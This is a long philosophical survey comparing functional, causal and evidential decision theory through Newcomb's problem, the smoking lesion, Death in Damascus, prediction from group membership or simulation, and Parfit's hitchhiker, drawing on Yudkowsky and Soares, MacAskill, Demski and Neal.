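FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, while the FDT agent intervenes on the output of the decision function she is running, which her graph must include as a separate variable. Levinstein and Soares's slogan for FDT is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The rules also handle observations differently, which matters when an agent has already seen the result of the prediction. CDT, EDT and FDT give the same advice if the agent's act causes every correlation between it and the rest of the world.

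To apply FDT to Newcomb's problem, the agent draws one arrow from the output of her decision function to her act and another from that output to the prediction. If she sets the output to "one box", the chance that the predictor filled the opaque box is 0.99, and the expected value is $990,000. If she sets it to "two boxes", that chance is 0.01 and the expected value is only $11,000, so she one-boxes.

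If this agent knows that she follows FDT, she is almost certain to one-box and therefore about 99 per cent sure that the box is full. She still shouldn't change her mind at the last moment and take the other $1,000 as well. To consider taking both boxes, she has to suppose that her decision function outputs "two boxes", and on that supposition the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty. So she doesn't treat the full box as fixed when she compares her options.

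A two-boxer's dominance argument relies on holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They also point out that each theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed. If the link between prediction and choice is held fixed, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats dominance as neutral between the theories. But it gives a causal decision theorist no independent reason to hold the link fixed, since she thinks the contents of the box are the kind of fact an agent should hold fixed.

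In the graph for the smoking lesion problem, an arrow still runs from the decision function to the act, but none runs from the function to the cancer. The agent's chance of cancer is the same whichever output she considers, so smoking is better.

The full calculation is a little more complicated, because the lesion is supposed to work by making people like smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people without the lesion slightly dislike smoking. The lesion then determines which of two decision functions a person runs, and she can't tell by introspection which one it is. Let L be the probability that she has the lesion, and let q be the probability that the function of people without it outputs "smoke". For the function that people with the lesion run, the values are

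smoke: L × $11,000 + (1 − L) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

refrain: L × $10,000 + (1 − L) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The second part is the same in both lines, because if she doesn't have the lesion, the other function controls what she does. Smoking is therefore better by L × $1,000, which is $200 if a fifth of people have the lesion.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
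| Smoking lesion | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke |

The smoking lesion is less damaging to EDT than the table suggests. Ellery Eells objected in 1984 that an agent would normally know whether she wanted to smoke. If she notices the desire, she already has the bad news about her health, and smoking gives her no further evidence. This reply, known as the *tickle defence*, gives a version of EDT that recommends smoking, but also recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the case is contrived and recommend that philosophers stop using it. They add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation for an EDT agent to worry about.

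One of their replacements is the *cosmic ray problem*. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit her. An EDT agent with that belief takes the $1, which makes her belief true. CDT and FDT agents take the $100. The example depends on an odd starting belief, but it shows how an agent can lose money by acting on a correlation that exists only because of her own past choices.

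### From Drescher to functional decision theory

Several writers developed this idea, mostly outside philosophy journals. In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that an act can be a means to an end it does not cause. He also devised the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent decides how to respond to each observation she might make, and judges a response by her *prior*, the probabilities she had before observing anything. Her policy can still assign different acts to different observations, but she doesn't discard the possibilities that her observation rules out.

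Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) used causal graphs with extra variables for the outputs of abstract computations. Unlike Dai's agent, an agent who follows it revises her probabilities in the ordinary way before she chooses. FDT (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) kept the graphs but dropped that revision and instead changed which variable the agent intervenes on. The paper's formula selects single acts, although Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that selects whole policies. Abram Demski, who has worked on these theories, describes FDT as an umbrella term for the whole group and says its vagueness was partly deliberate.

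FDT had difficulty getting into philosophy journals. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for one of them and recommended further major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems.

Levinstein and Soares changed the argument for FDT more than the theory. They concede that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, so they rely mainly on problems in which CDT's advice is unstable. In *Death in Damascus*, Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. Death chose his destination yesterday by perfectly predicting hers. CDT favours fleeing if she is confident she will stay, and staying if she is confident she will flee. An FDT agent reasons that Death would be in whichever city her decision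 function selected, so she stays and saves the dollar.

In the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version of this story, fleeing is free, but for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin and use it to choose the city. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so buying it gives her an even chance of survival. Without it, she is certain to die. CDT values buying the coin at $499. But because CDT treats Death's location as independent of her choice, it always values at least one of the two cities at $500 or more, so she doesn't buy the coin. EDT and FDT recommend buying it. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would turn the coin down, although they allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it.

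This seems a stronger case against CDT than Newcomb's problem, since nobody can say that Death is rewarding irrationality. But Death must be able to foresee even a choice that the agent makes by tossing an imaginary coin. Neal argues that in realistic versions of a similarly unstable problem about insurance, anyone who reasoned by CDT would end up choosing more or less at random, even without meaning to. Ruling out randomising would then rule out reasoning by CDT. He leaves open whether the same is true of other problems that seem to count against CDT.

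### Supposing that a function has a different output

If a decision function outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent has to ask what would happen if that function output "two boxes" for the same input, which is logically impossible. Philosophers call conditionals with an impossible "if" clause *counterpossibles*, and they have no agreed theory of how to reason with them.

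Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They would like an operation that takes any mathematical statement and describes how things would be if it were true, but they don't know how to define one. Their formula instead takes the graph G as given, including the arrows out of the decision function. Pearl worked out how to discover causal arrows through observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

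They also argue that the agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. That supposition is possible, but the predictor studied the function she actually has. To keep the prediction in line with her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor responding as though her actual function behaved like the substitute, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

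Yudkowsky and Soares argue in defence that people already manage this sort of reasoning. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians don't know which one it is, whereas an FDT agent can be almost certain that her function outputs "one box" and still have to work out what would follow if it didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no definition of probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement.

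In Sjölander's 2026 account of counterfactuals, an intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. An FDT agent therefore has no trouble with the output her function actually has. To consider any other output, she would need to delete the equation that determines her function's output and keep the rest. That is easy to imagine for smoking, because a person's habits could change while the laws of biology stayed the same. But a function's output follows from its definition and the rules of logic, and it isn't clear which of those she could remove without affecting all the other mathematics in her model.

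The philosopher William MacAskill takes this objection further in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He says that when he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he gets a world with radically different laws of nature, perhaps without atoms or electrons. Such a world would contain nothing of value, and it would differ from ours in much more than how much money a predictor left in a box. He concludes that without an account of the right counterfactuals, FDT is less a decision theory than "a promissory note".

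In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski agreed that the difficulty is serious and said it would look damning if another approach could avoid it, but he doubted that any can. An EDT agent that is a computer program, for instance, might be able to prove what it will do, and would then have to consider acts it knows it won't perform. Demski at first argued that CDT has the same problem because physics is mathematics. He withdrew the argument after another commenter pointed out that there is a well-defined answer to what a physical system would do if its state suddenly changed. CDT therefore seems to have an advantage here, at least for now.

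Demski also mentions simplified settings in which timeless theories work without the missing account. One represents a decision problem as a single-player game. A policy assigns a move to each state of information, and the best policy has the highest expected utility before play begins. This setting requires only ordinary game theory and covers many of the standard predictor problems, but Demski says it leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about mathematical facts.

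The lack of a general method matters most when it isn't obvious how to draw the graph. In Andy Egan's *Psychopath Button* (2007), an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live among them than die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath means being disposed to act in certain ways. Whether she is one then depends on the output of her decision function, so she shouldn't press the button. But they accept that one could also treat psychopathy as a condition that bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her behaviour directly. FDT would then use her initial probability of being a psychopath, and might recommend pressing.

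Levinstein and Soares use that second kind of graph for *Murder Lesion*, a problem that the philosopher James Joyce discussed in 2012. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A hit would improve life in her country by 10, and a miss would make it worse by 30. A fifth of the population has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit. On their reading, the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's decision function but doesn't alter its output. When the function is in control, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends it. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the average shot makes things worse by nearly 17.

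Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and they attribute this to factors that no recommendation could change. Two-boxers give much the same explanation for leaving Newcomb's problem with only $1,000. These explanations differ only if the prediction in Newcomb's problem really depends on the agent's decision function, so FDT's claim to do better depends on how the agent draws the arrows in her causal graph.

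### Which algorithm a physical process runs

MacAskill also doubts that the arrows correspond to anything in the world. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The calculator is computing the negative of each answer if the sign means what it means here, but it is running the same algorithm as ours in a different notation if people there use the sign for positive numbers. He sees no further fact about which algorithm it is running. By the same reasoning, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would depend on how someone interpreted its output, and so would FDT's advice.

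One commenter answered that the two calculators are *isomorphic*: their outputs match one to one, which is all that's needed. If a simulation answers in French, the agent can see that "deux boîtes" corresponds to her own "two boxes". She can also ignore differences in speed or power use, because they don't affect what the predictor puts in the box.

This deals well with the minus signs, but it makes MacAskill's other example harder to answer. He says most accounts of computation allow a physical process to run many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to map its states onto the steps of a computation. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function under one of these mappings. If she supposed that her function had a different output, she would then have to suppose a different economy too. A defender of FDT needs a principle that accepts the translation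 from French but rejects the mapping from the economy.

Demski doesn't claim to have a satisfying account, and he calls the excess of mappings one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks that other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also require facts about which computations are happening. He also suggests that logical counterfactuals may be subjective in the way that a Bayesian's probabilities are, so that the agent supplies them as part of her view of the problem. This would let her reach a decision, but two agents who agreed about every physical fact could then get opposite advice from FDT. Demski grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

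### Where dependence begins

MacAskill objects that FDT's recommendations change discontinuously. Suppose a physical condition, S, makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. S is like the smoking lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that S affects the money through another agent, who examines S and fills the box if it shows that the person will one-box. This looks like prediction, so MacAskill presumes that FDT would recommend one-boxing. It seems arbitrary that the extra step should matter so much. One could also make S gradually more complicated until it resembled a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

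A commenter at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, rejected the first example. On his graph, S comes before the agent's decision whether or not anyone examines S, so adding an observer doesn't make the money depend on her decision function. FDT would therefore recommend two-boxing in both cases. This removes the jump, but it also means that the agent sometimes has no reason to one-box even when a predictor inspects her and forecasts her choice correctly.

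The more common reply is that any theory's advice can change abruptly. A traveller choosing between two hotels can switch when the price difference changes by a penny. Demski adds that CDT's advice can change just as suddenly when an agent becomes slightly more confident that her act has a certain effect.

The hotel comparison works if dependence is a matter of degree. Suppose the agent has probability c that the prediction depends on her decision function, and that a predictor of that kind is 99 per cent accurate. Otherwise, the chance of a full box is the same whatever she does. With the usual sums, FDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

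c × 0.98 × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is positive when c is greater than about 0.00102. The advantage of one-boxing rises smoothly as c increases, and the two options are equally good at that threshold. An agent who thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that the prediction depends on her way of deciding should one-box.

This answers the objection for an agent who is unsure what kind of process she faces. But MacAskill's series can also be a problem for an agent who knows every physical detail of each process in it. She has no ordinary uncertainty to express as a probability, so she needs dependence itself to come in degrees. Levinstein and Soares suggest something like this when they say that the output of a decent but imperfect model of the agent should still vary with the agent's own output. They add that this requires a measure of similarity between algorithms, and that nobody has yet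 worked one out.

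## Predicting from group membership and predicting by simulation

Even a precise measure of similarity between algorithms would not help with a predictor that has no model of the agent's reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. Another predictor might rely on the agent's past behaviour. A third might paint the transparent box green, knowing that this is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. None of these predictors reproduces her decision function, but each could be accurate enough to set up a Newcomb problem.

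Suppose there are equal numbers of Scottish and English participants, and 90 per cent of the Scots one-box while 90 per cent of the English two-box. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing for every Scot and two-boxing for every English participant correctly predicts 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers. A predictor that simulates each person's reasoning and errs one time in ten is equally accurate. An FDT agent would one-box if the predictor had modelled her reasoning, but two-box if it had only looked at her nationality, because she would treat the link between her nationality and her choice as a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and the lesion.

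*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) describes FDT as close to CDT in structure, but with a different boundary between what is upstream and downstream of the agent's choice. FDT treats a forecast that comes from modelling her reasoning as downstream. If the forecast is based on her nationality, which is upstream, an FDT agent gives the million the same probability whichever act she considers.

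### Replies to the Scots and English case

MacAskill thinks this is a serious problem for FDT. Most ways of predicting what people do don't involve running anything like their algorithm, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which motivated the theory.

Demski suggested accepting two-boxing in these cases. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he distinguishes *evidential* Newcomb problems, in which the agent's act is evidence about the forecast, from *functional* ones, in which the forecast depends on her decision function. If both boxes are transparent, the problem is functional but not evidential, since she can already see the money. Some problems may well be evidential but not functional. A commenter who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said an agent should ask whether the predictor is using features that she can control through her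 decision. If it is rewarding people for being Scottish, for example, her decision can't change whether she qualifies, so she may as well take the extra $1,000.

MacAskill answers that FDT has then lost much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. This is a good objection to anyone who adopted FDT because one-boxers end up richer, since they do so whether the predictor studies their reasoning or their nationality. It is weaker against someone who one-boxes because she thinks the forecast depends on her decision. Demski agrees that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing more often than one would like, and he would prefer an account of logical counterfactuals that allowed one-boxing more widely.

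He also suggests that some dependence may remain even when the predictor looks only at nationality. Suppose the agent is Scottish, and a tenth of Scots, including her, grew up with a fairy tale that contributes to her two-boxing. When she supposes that her decision function has a different output, she should perhaps suppose that the others who grew up with the tale choose differently too. That change of ten percentage points would reverse the majority, and so the forecast, if 55 per cent of Scots two-box, but not if 90 per cent do.

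Demski says that this greatly weakens the connection between choice and forecast, perhaps by too much to matter. But with the usual sums, even a weak connection can be enough to favor one-boxing. An FDT agent who is unsure how many Scots two-box should one-box if she thinks the chance that the shift would change the forecast is more than one in a thousand. Whether she should one-box therefore depends on how many people in her group decide as she does, and for the same reasons.

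A commenter pointed out that an Englishman who knows how the predictor works has no chance of finding the million, even if he one-boxes. EDT therefore also recommends that he two-box. The case is incomplete as stated, because it separates EDT from FDT only if the agent doesn't know how the predictor treats her group or doesn't know which group she is in.

### Building a predictor from categories

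Neal studies prediction from group membership because it needs no new technology. His predictor sorts participants into categories using ordinary facts about them, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 centimetres and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four yes-or-no facts give sixteen categories. A fact can help predict choices without influencing them. For example, height might help only because shorter people are more likely to be women, and women might choose differently from men on average.

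The predictor needs to know how large each category is and how many of its members one-box. One of Neal's examples has only two categories.

| | Larger category | Smaller category |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Members who one-box | 5% | 55% |
| Members for whom the predictor forecasts one-boxing | 13.9% | 100% |

The obvious method is to forecast that each person will do what most members of their category do. This would correctly predict 89.4 per cent of two-boxers but only 73.3 per cent of one-boxers. To make the two figures equal, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of people in the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77 per cent of both one-boxers and two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy possible with these categories. Overall accuracy falls from 87 to 77 per cent, but Neal wants accuracy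 to be the same for both choices.

The predictor has to deceive people to find out how many of them one-box. Their answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money, so it must convince a sample of them that they are facing a real predictor with a stated accuracy. It could bribe others to pose as past participants and vouch for its record. If the results show that it can't reach the accuracy it claimed, it recruits a new sample and claims a lower accuracy, repeating this until the claim is true. Neal admits that this process might never reach a useful accuracy, but thinks that unlikely. He offers the scheme as an answer to philosophers such as Ahmed, who has called Newcomb's problem science fiction that no real person will ever face.

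### What the participant knows about herself

A participant who follows EDT also needs to believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to her. Neal therefore adds the condition that nothing she knows, including what she has noticed while deliberating, should change the probability that the forecast is correct, given either choice.

He uses the condition to criticise a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019). An oracle who is right 99 per cent of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates have just scoffed at someone for taking one box. She takes both and finds the opaque box empty. The story makes fun of two-boxers, but Neal points out that she could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty. She knew what the oracle had asked and how philosophy students choose, so one-boxing would have got her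 nothing, and the Englishman is in the same position.

Neal concludes that if the predictor is 70 per cent accurate, a participant who doesn't know her category should believe there is exactly a 70 per cent chance that it forecast her choice correctly, even if she knows everything else about the method. She could easily be unaware of her category if it depends on gene variants or brain volume. If she knows her category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for its members, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast.

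Many participants would be somewhere in between, knowing their category but not how its members tend to choose. With two categories of equal size and no reason to expect either to favour one-boxing, the figure is still 70 per cent. If one category contains 80 per cent of the population, the figure is 71.7 per cent for its members and 63.1 per cent for everyone else. Private knowledge similarly changes the figure. In another example, it falls to 56.2 per cent for a participant who knows that she is in the fifth of the population with some trait that the predictor ignores.

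These departures break Neal's condition but make little difference to EDT's advice. At 56.2 per cent accuracy, the rate difference is 0.124, far above the 0.001 needed for EDT to recommend one-boxing with the usual payoffs. In Neal's most lopsided example, the participant is in the smaller category and starts with definite views about how people in each category choose. The forecast then has a 76.9 per cent chance of being correct if she one-boxes and only 28.7 per cent if she two-boxes. So she finds the million with probability 0.769 if she one-boxes and 0.713 if she two-boxes. The difference is only 0.056, but EDT still recommends one-boxing. It would recommend two-boxing only if she knew almost everything about the predictor's method.

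### The tickle defence

Knowing her own inclinations can have the same effect on a participant as knowing her category. Suppose a predictor reads only people's first inclinations, and 90 per cent of people follow them. If the participant notices that she is inclined to one-box, she can conclude that the opaque box is full, so taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If she is inclined to two-box, she can conclude that it is empty, so taking it alone is worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000. EDT recommends two-boxing in either case, because once she knows her inclination, her act adds no evidence about the forecast.

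This is Eells's tickle defence, with the agent's first inclination in place of the desire to smoke (the "tickle"). The defence requires that the common cause work only through her beliefs and desires, and that she be sufficiently aware of them.

Neal suspects that the tickle defence gives the right answer to the smoking lesion problem for the wrong reason. Nearly everyone agrees that one should smoke in that story, but he doubts that they are thinking about tickles. He suggests that they are reasoning causally, and that the defence is a later attempt to remove causation from the explanation. He also points out that a lesion could affect people's choices without producing a tickle, by influencing which decision rule they follow.

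Ahmed thinks this is absurd. A realistic lesion would also lead people to smoke if they had never heard of the correlation with cancer, and CDT and EDT give those people the same advice. So the lesion couldn't work by making them prefer one theory to the other. Neal answers with a different scenario. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Some people smoke and others abstain, and interviews find no difference in their beliefs or desires. The lesion must then be affecting how they decide.

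Eells objected instead that a common cause can't affect which rule a *rational* person uses. Neal replies that this assumes everyone in the story already accepts the correct decision theory, when the debate over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can be wrong about it for decades.

In Neal's version, an EDT agent abstains and a CDT agent smokes. Neal thinks smoking is still the right choice. He asks whether you would do something you considered irrational to avoid cancer if you noticed that people who decide rationally get cancer more often than people who don't. The comparison is less persuasive to a follower of EDT, who doesn't consider abstaining irrational in these circumstances.

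Newcomb's problem resembles this version of the smoking story more than the original. All the participants want money and believe the same things about the setup, so differences in their choices must come mainly from how they decide. The tickle defence applies only if a participant can tell, before she chooses, what the predictor has detected about her.

### The impersonal problem and the case for two-boxing

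Neal argues for two-boxing using an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. The predictor finds out what proportion of a population one-boxes, then puts the million in every opaque box if most people one-box and in none if most two-box. Participants learn only that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, for example 80 or 20 per cent.

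Suppose a participant starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely and considers herself typical. If she one-boxes, the probability that one-boxers are the majority is

0.5 × R / [0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)] = R

By the same reasoning, if she two-boxes, two-boxers are the majority with probability R. At R = 0.8, the expected value under EDT is $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing, the same as with an ordinary predictor that is 80 per cent accurate. CDT recommends two-boxing as usual.

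But one-boxers can no longer ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, because either everyone in a population finds the million or no one does. Two-boxers therefore leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same population. Each one-boxer expects to be rich only because she takes her own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

A one-boxer could answer by comparing populations. If half the populations have 80 per cent one-boxers and half have 20 per cent, then one-boxers across all of them average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. The argument from average winnings holds only if she counts everyone who might face the problem, rather than just the people in her own population. Neal's example is effective because it makes the comparison within a single population seem natural. An FDT agent would instead need to know how many people in the population choose as they do because they share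 her decision function.

Neal then applies the lesson to ordinary prediction from categories. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in diet, church and whether they grew up reading *Peer Gynt* or *The Divine Comedy*. A predictor there is 80 per cent accurate, perhaps using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant who reaches for both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty. This must have some causal explanation, but she does not know which of the countless differences between the townspeople is responsible.

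Neal thinks that if she knew all the causal connections, it would be clear that she should take both boxes, just as it is clear that one should smoke in the lesion problem. Since this is true whatever the connections are, he concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know them. He suspects that people one-box partly because they can't picture so many possible causes at once, and fall back on the quasi-magical thinking that Shafir and Tversky described.

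John Pollock made a similar argument in 2010, with a predictor that looks for a single gene. He claimed that anyone who took a genetic test would two-box whatever the result, so she should also two-box without the test and should refuse to pay $500 for it. Ahmed objects that the test changes the problem she faces, because her act is evidence of what is in the box before the test but not after it. Anyone who assumes that this change makes no difference is already assuming that EDT is wrong.

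Ahmed seems right that the argument can't refute EDT without a further premise. Neal tries to supply one using the version of the smoking problem where the lesion affects people's decision rules. He says an EDT agent would pay to find out whether she had the lesion and then smoke regardless of the result, which he finds clearly irrational.

In Newcomb's problem, how much the agent would pay for information depends on whether the predictor could foresee her request for it. Suppose the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, the offer of Pollock's test comes as a surprise after the prediction, and the agent is sure that she would otherwise have one-boxed. One-boxing without the test is worth $900,000. If asking for the test doesn't make a full box any less likely, paying for it and then two-boxing is worth $900,500, so she pays. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which the predictor also foresees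 whether she will look inside the box. In that case, an EDT agent pays $1 to *avoid* looking, because she knows that if she looked, she would two-box and the predictor would have left the box empty. They don't find this especially troubling, since she only prevents a later choice that she now regards as a mistake.

FDT also has an answer to Neal's argument. His list of possible common causes includes skill at logical reasoning and the examples of deliberation that people grew up with. Some of these might work by giving many townspeople the same decision function. To the extent that they do, an FDT agent would say that the predictor's data depend on that function's output, and that she shouldn't hold the contents of the box fixed.

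### An agent who may be the simulation

Predicting from group membership has limited accuracy. Neal argues that to be right 99.99 per cent of the time, a predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail. It would also have to simulate her surroundings, since her choice might depend on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation.

Predicting by simulation changes the problem for CDT. Neal assumes *functionalism*, the view that anything with the right pattern of mental processes is conscious, whatever it is made of. A sufficiently detailed simulation would then be a conscious being with the same thoughts as the participant. Someone deliberating about the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation.

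If she is the original, the boxes are already in front of her, and one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the boxes yet and is waiting to see what she does. One-boxing then *causes* the original to receive an extra $1,000,000. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half and assumes that she cares about what the original gets. Under CDT, one-boxing is then better by

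0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so a CDT agent one-boxes. She doesn't need to think the possibilities equally likely. A probability of just over one in a thousand that she is the simulation would be enough.

Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is r × $999,000, where r is the probability that the original and the simulation make the same choice. This is about twice the CDT figure when r is close to 1. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence of what her counterpart does, while a CDT agent holds her counterpart's choice fixed and counts only the effect of her own. An FDT agent also one-boxes, but her reasoning requires only that the forecast depend on her decision function, not that the simulation be conscious.

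Neal finds that if the predictor runs several simulations, each somewhat unreliable, a participant can do best by choosing at random between one box and two. This might happen if the predictor goes by the majority. When nearly all the simulations one-box, a single one that two-boxes is unlikely to change the result, and the real participant gains $1,000 by two-boxing. But if too many simulations two-box, the predictor leaves out the million, so two-boxing occasionally can be better than always or never doing it.

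A simulated person may or may not care about the original. She will presumably cease to exist once she has chosen, and the money goes to somebody else. If she cares only about herself, Neal says, she should decide as though she were the original, since her choice won't affect her if she is the simulation. CDT then recommends two-boxing again, while EDT still recommends one-boxing. Neal finds such indifference to the original bizarre. A person changes from one minute to the next, so someone who cared nothing for a near-perfect copy of herself would have trouble explaining why she cared about her own future.

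In the comments on MacAskill's essay, a defender of updateless decision theory was less sure about a related case involving copies. Updateless agents rank whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so they automatically care about their copies. But humans seem to care about themselves in particular, and the commenter knew of no argument that they are wrong to do so.

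A two-boxer who rejects functionalism can also deny that the simulation is conscious. An agent who is certain that she is conscious would then know that she is the original. Neal accepts this, and says that she should then treat the simulation like prediction from categories and take both boxes. Alternatively, the predictor might forecast her choice accurately without simulating her. Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy would be impossible without simulation, but he doesn't prove it, and his defence of CDT depends on it. If a highly accurate predictor reasoned about her decision function without creating a conscious copy, an FDT agent would one-box and a CDT agent would two-box.

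There are also physical reasons to doubt prediction by simulation, since quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state. Neal thinks it is probably possible in principle to simulate someone very similar, but that some people's choices would depend on details too fine to capture. He notes that the predictor's task would be easy if the participants were AI systems running on ordinary digital computers in artificial surroundings. He treats that case as a separate problem, partly because it isn't clear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

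A case in which the agent may be the simulation might not count as Newcomb's problem. The usual story specifies that the predictor fills the boxes before the agent deliberates, and such an agent can't be sure of that. Neal says that anyone who insists on this order should conclude that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible. A causal decision theorist can accept either description. She two-boxes when she is sure that the prediction came first, and one-boxes when her own choice may determine it.

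### Accuracy and policy-dependence combined

The table below shows what each theory recommends for the usual sums when the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. "High" accuracy means above the 0.5005 threshold, and "low" means from 0.5 up to that threshold. Where there is policy-dependence, it accounts for all of the predictor's accuracy. Nothing the agent knows about herself stops her act from being evidence of the forecast, and she is sure that she is not a simulation. If she thought she was as likely to be the simulation as the original, and cared about what the original received, CDT would also recommend one-boxing in the first row.

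| Accuracy | Policy-dependence | Example | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | The predictor models the agent's reasoning and is right 90% of the time | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| High | Absent | The predictor uses a gene that the agent can't identify and is right 90% of the time | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Low | Present | The predictor models the agent's reasoning but nearly always replaces the result with a coin toss | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
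| Low | Absent | The predictor only tosses a coin | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

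## Parfit's hitchhiker: choosing after the prediction has taken effect

Unlike the agents in that table, the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker knows the prediction before he chooses. By the time he has to pay, the driver has already acted on her prediction by bringing him to town.

Parfit told the original story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He has nothing to give the stranger there, so he promises a large reward when they reach his home. But in the story he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and handing over the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. He also can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The stranger doesn't believe him, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

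Later versions raise the stakes and make the driver an expert. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, the traveller is about to die of thirst and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies tiny facial expressions. Both are perfectly selfish, so the traveller would not pay out of honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares's driver, who is 99 per cent accurate, is an unusually believable predictor because she has an ordinary reason to make a forecast, which is that she wants the money without having to go to court for it.

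### From the traveller's policy to the driver's judgement

The driver decides in the desert, but her decision can depend on what the traveller would do in town. This dependence involves several steps, any of which can fail.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The traveller's policy settles whether he would pay in town | Something else stops him, such as an empty bank account |
| In the desert, he correctly predicts whether he would pay | He deceives himself, or hasn't thought about how he will reason once he is safe |
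| His face shows whether he believes his own promise | He is a skilled liar, or so frightened that he looks like one |
| The driver reads his face correctly | She misreads him |
| The driver acts on what she has read | She takes everyone, or no one |

The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, another reference entry, concentrates on the traveller's prediction about himself. While he talks to the driver, he is already modelling his later decision. If he pays in the model, he can truthfully say that he will pay. The driver therefore only has to see the result of his modelling, not model his reasoning herself, much as someone might predict an agent's location from a reliable appointment book.

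A lie detector's accuracy concerns whether a promise is sincere, which is not quite the same as whether the traveller will keep it. Suppose he predicts his own choice correctly with probability s, and the driver tells sincere promises from lies with probability d. Her forecast about payment is right if both of them are right or both are wrong, so

r = s × d + (1 − s) × (1 − d)

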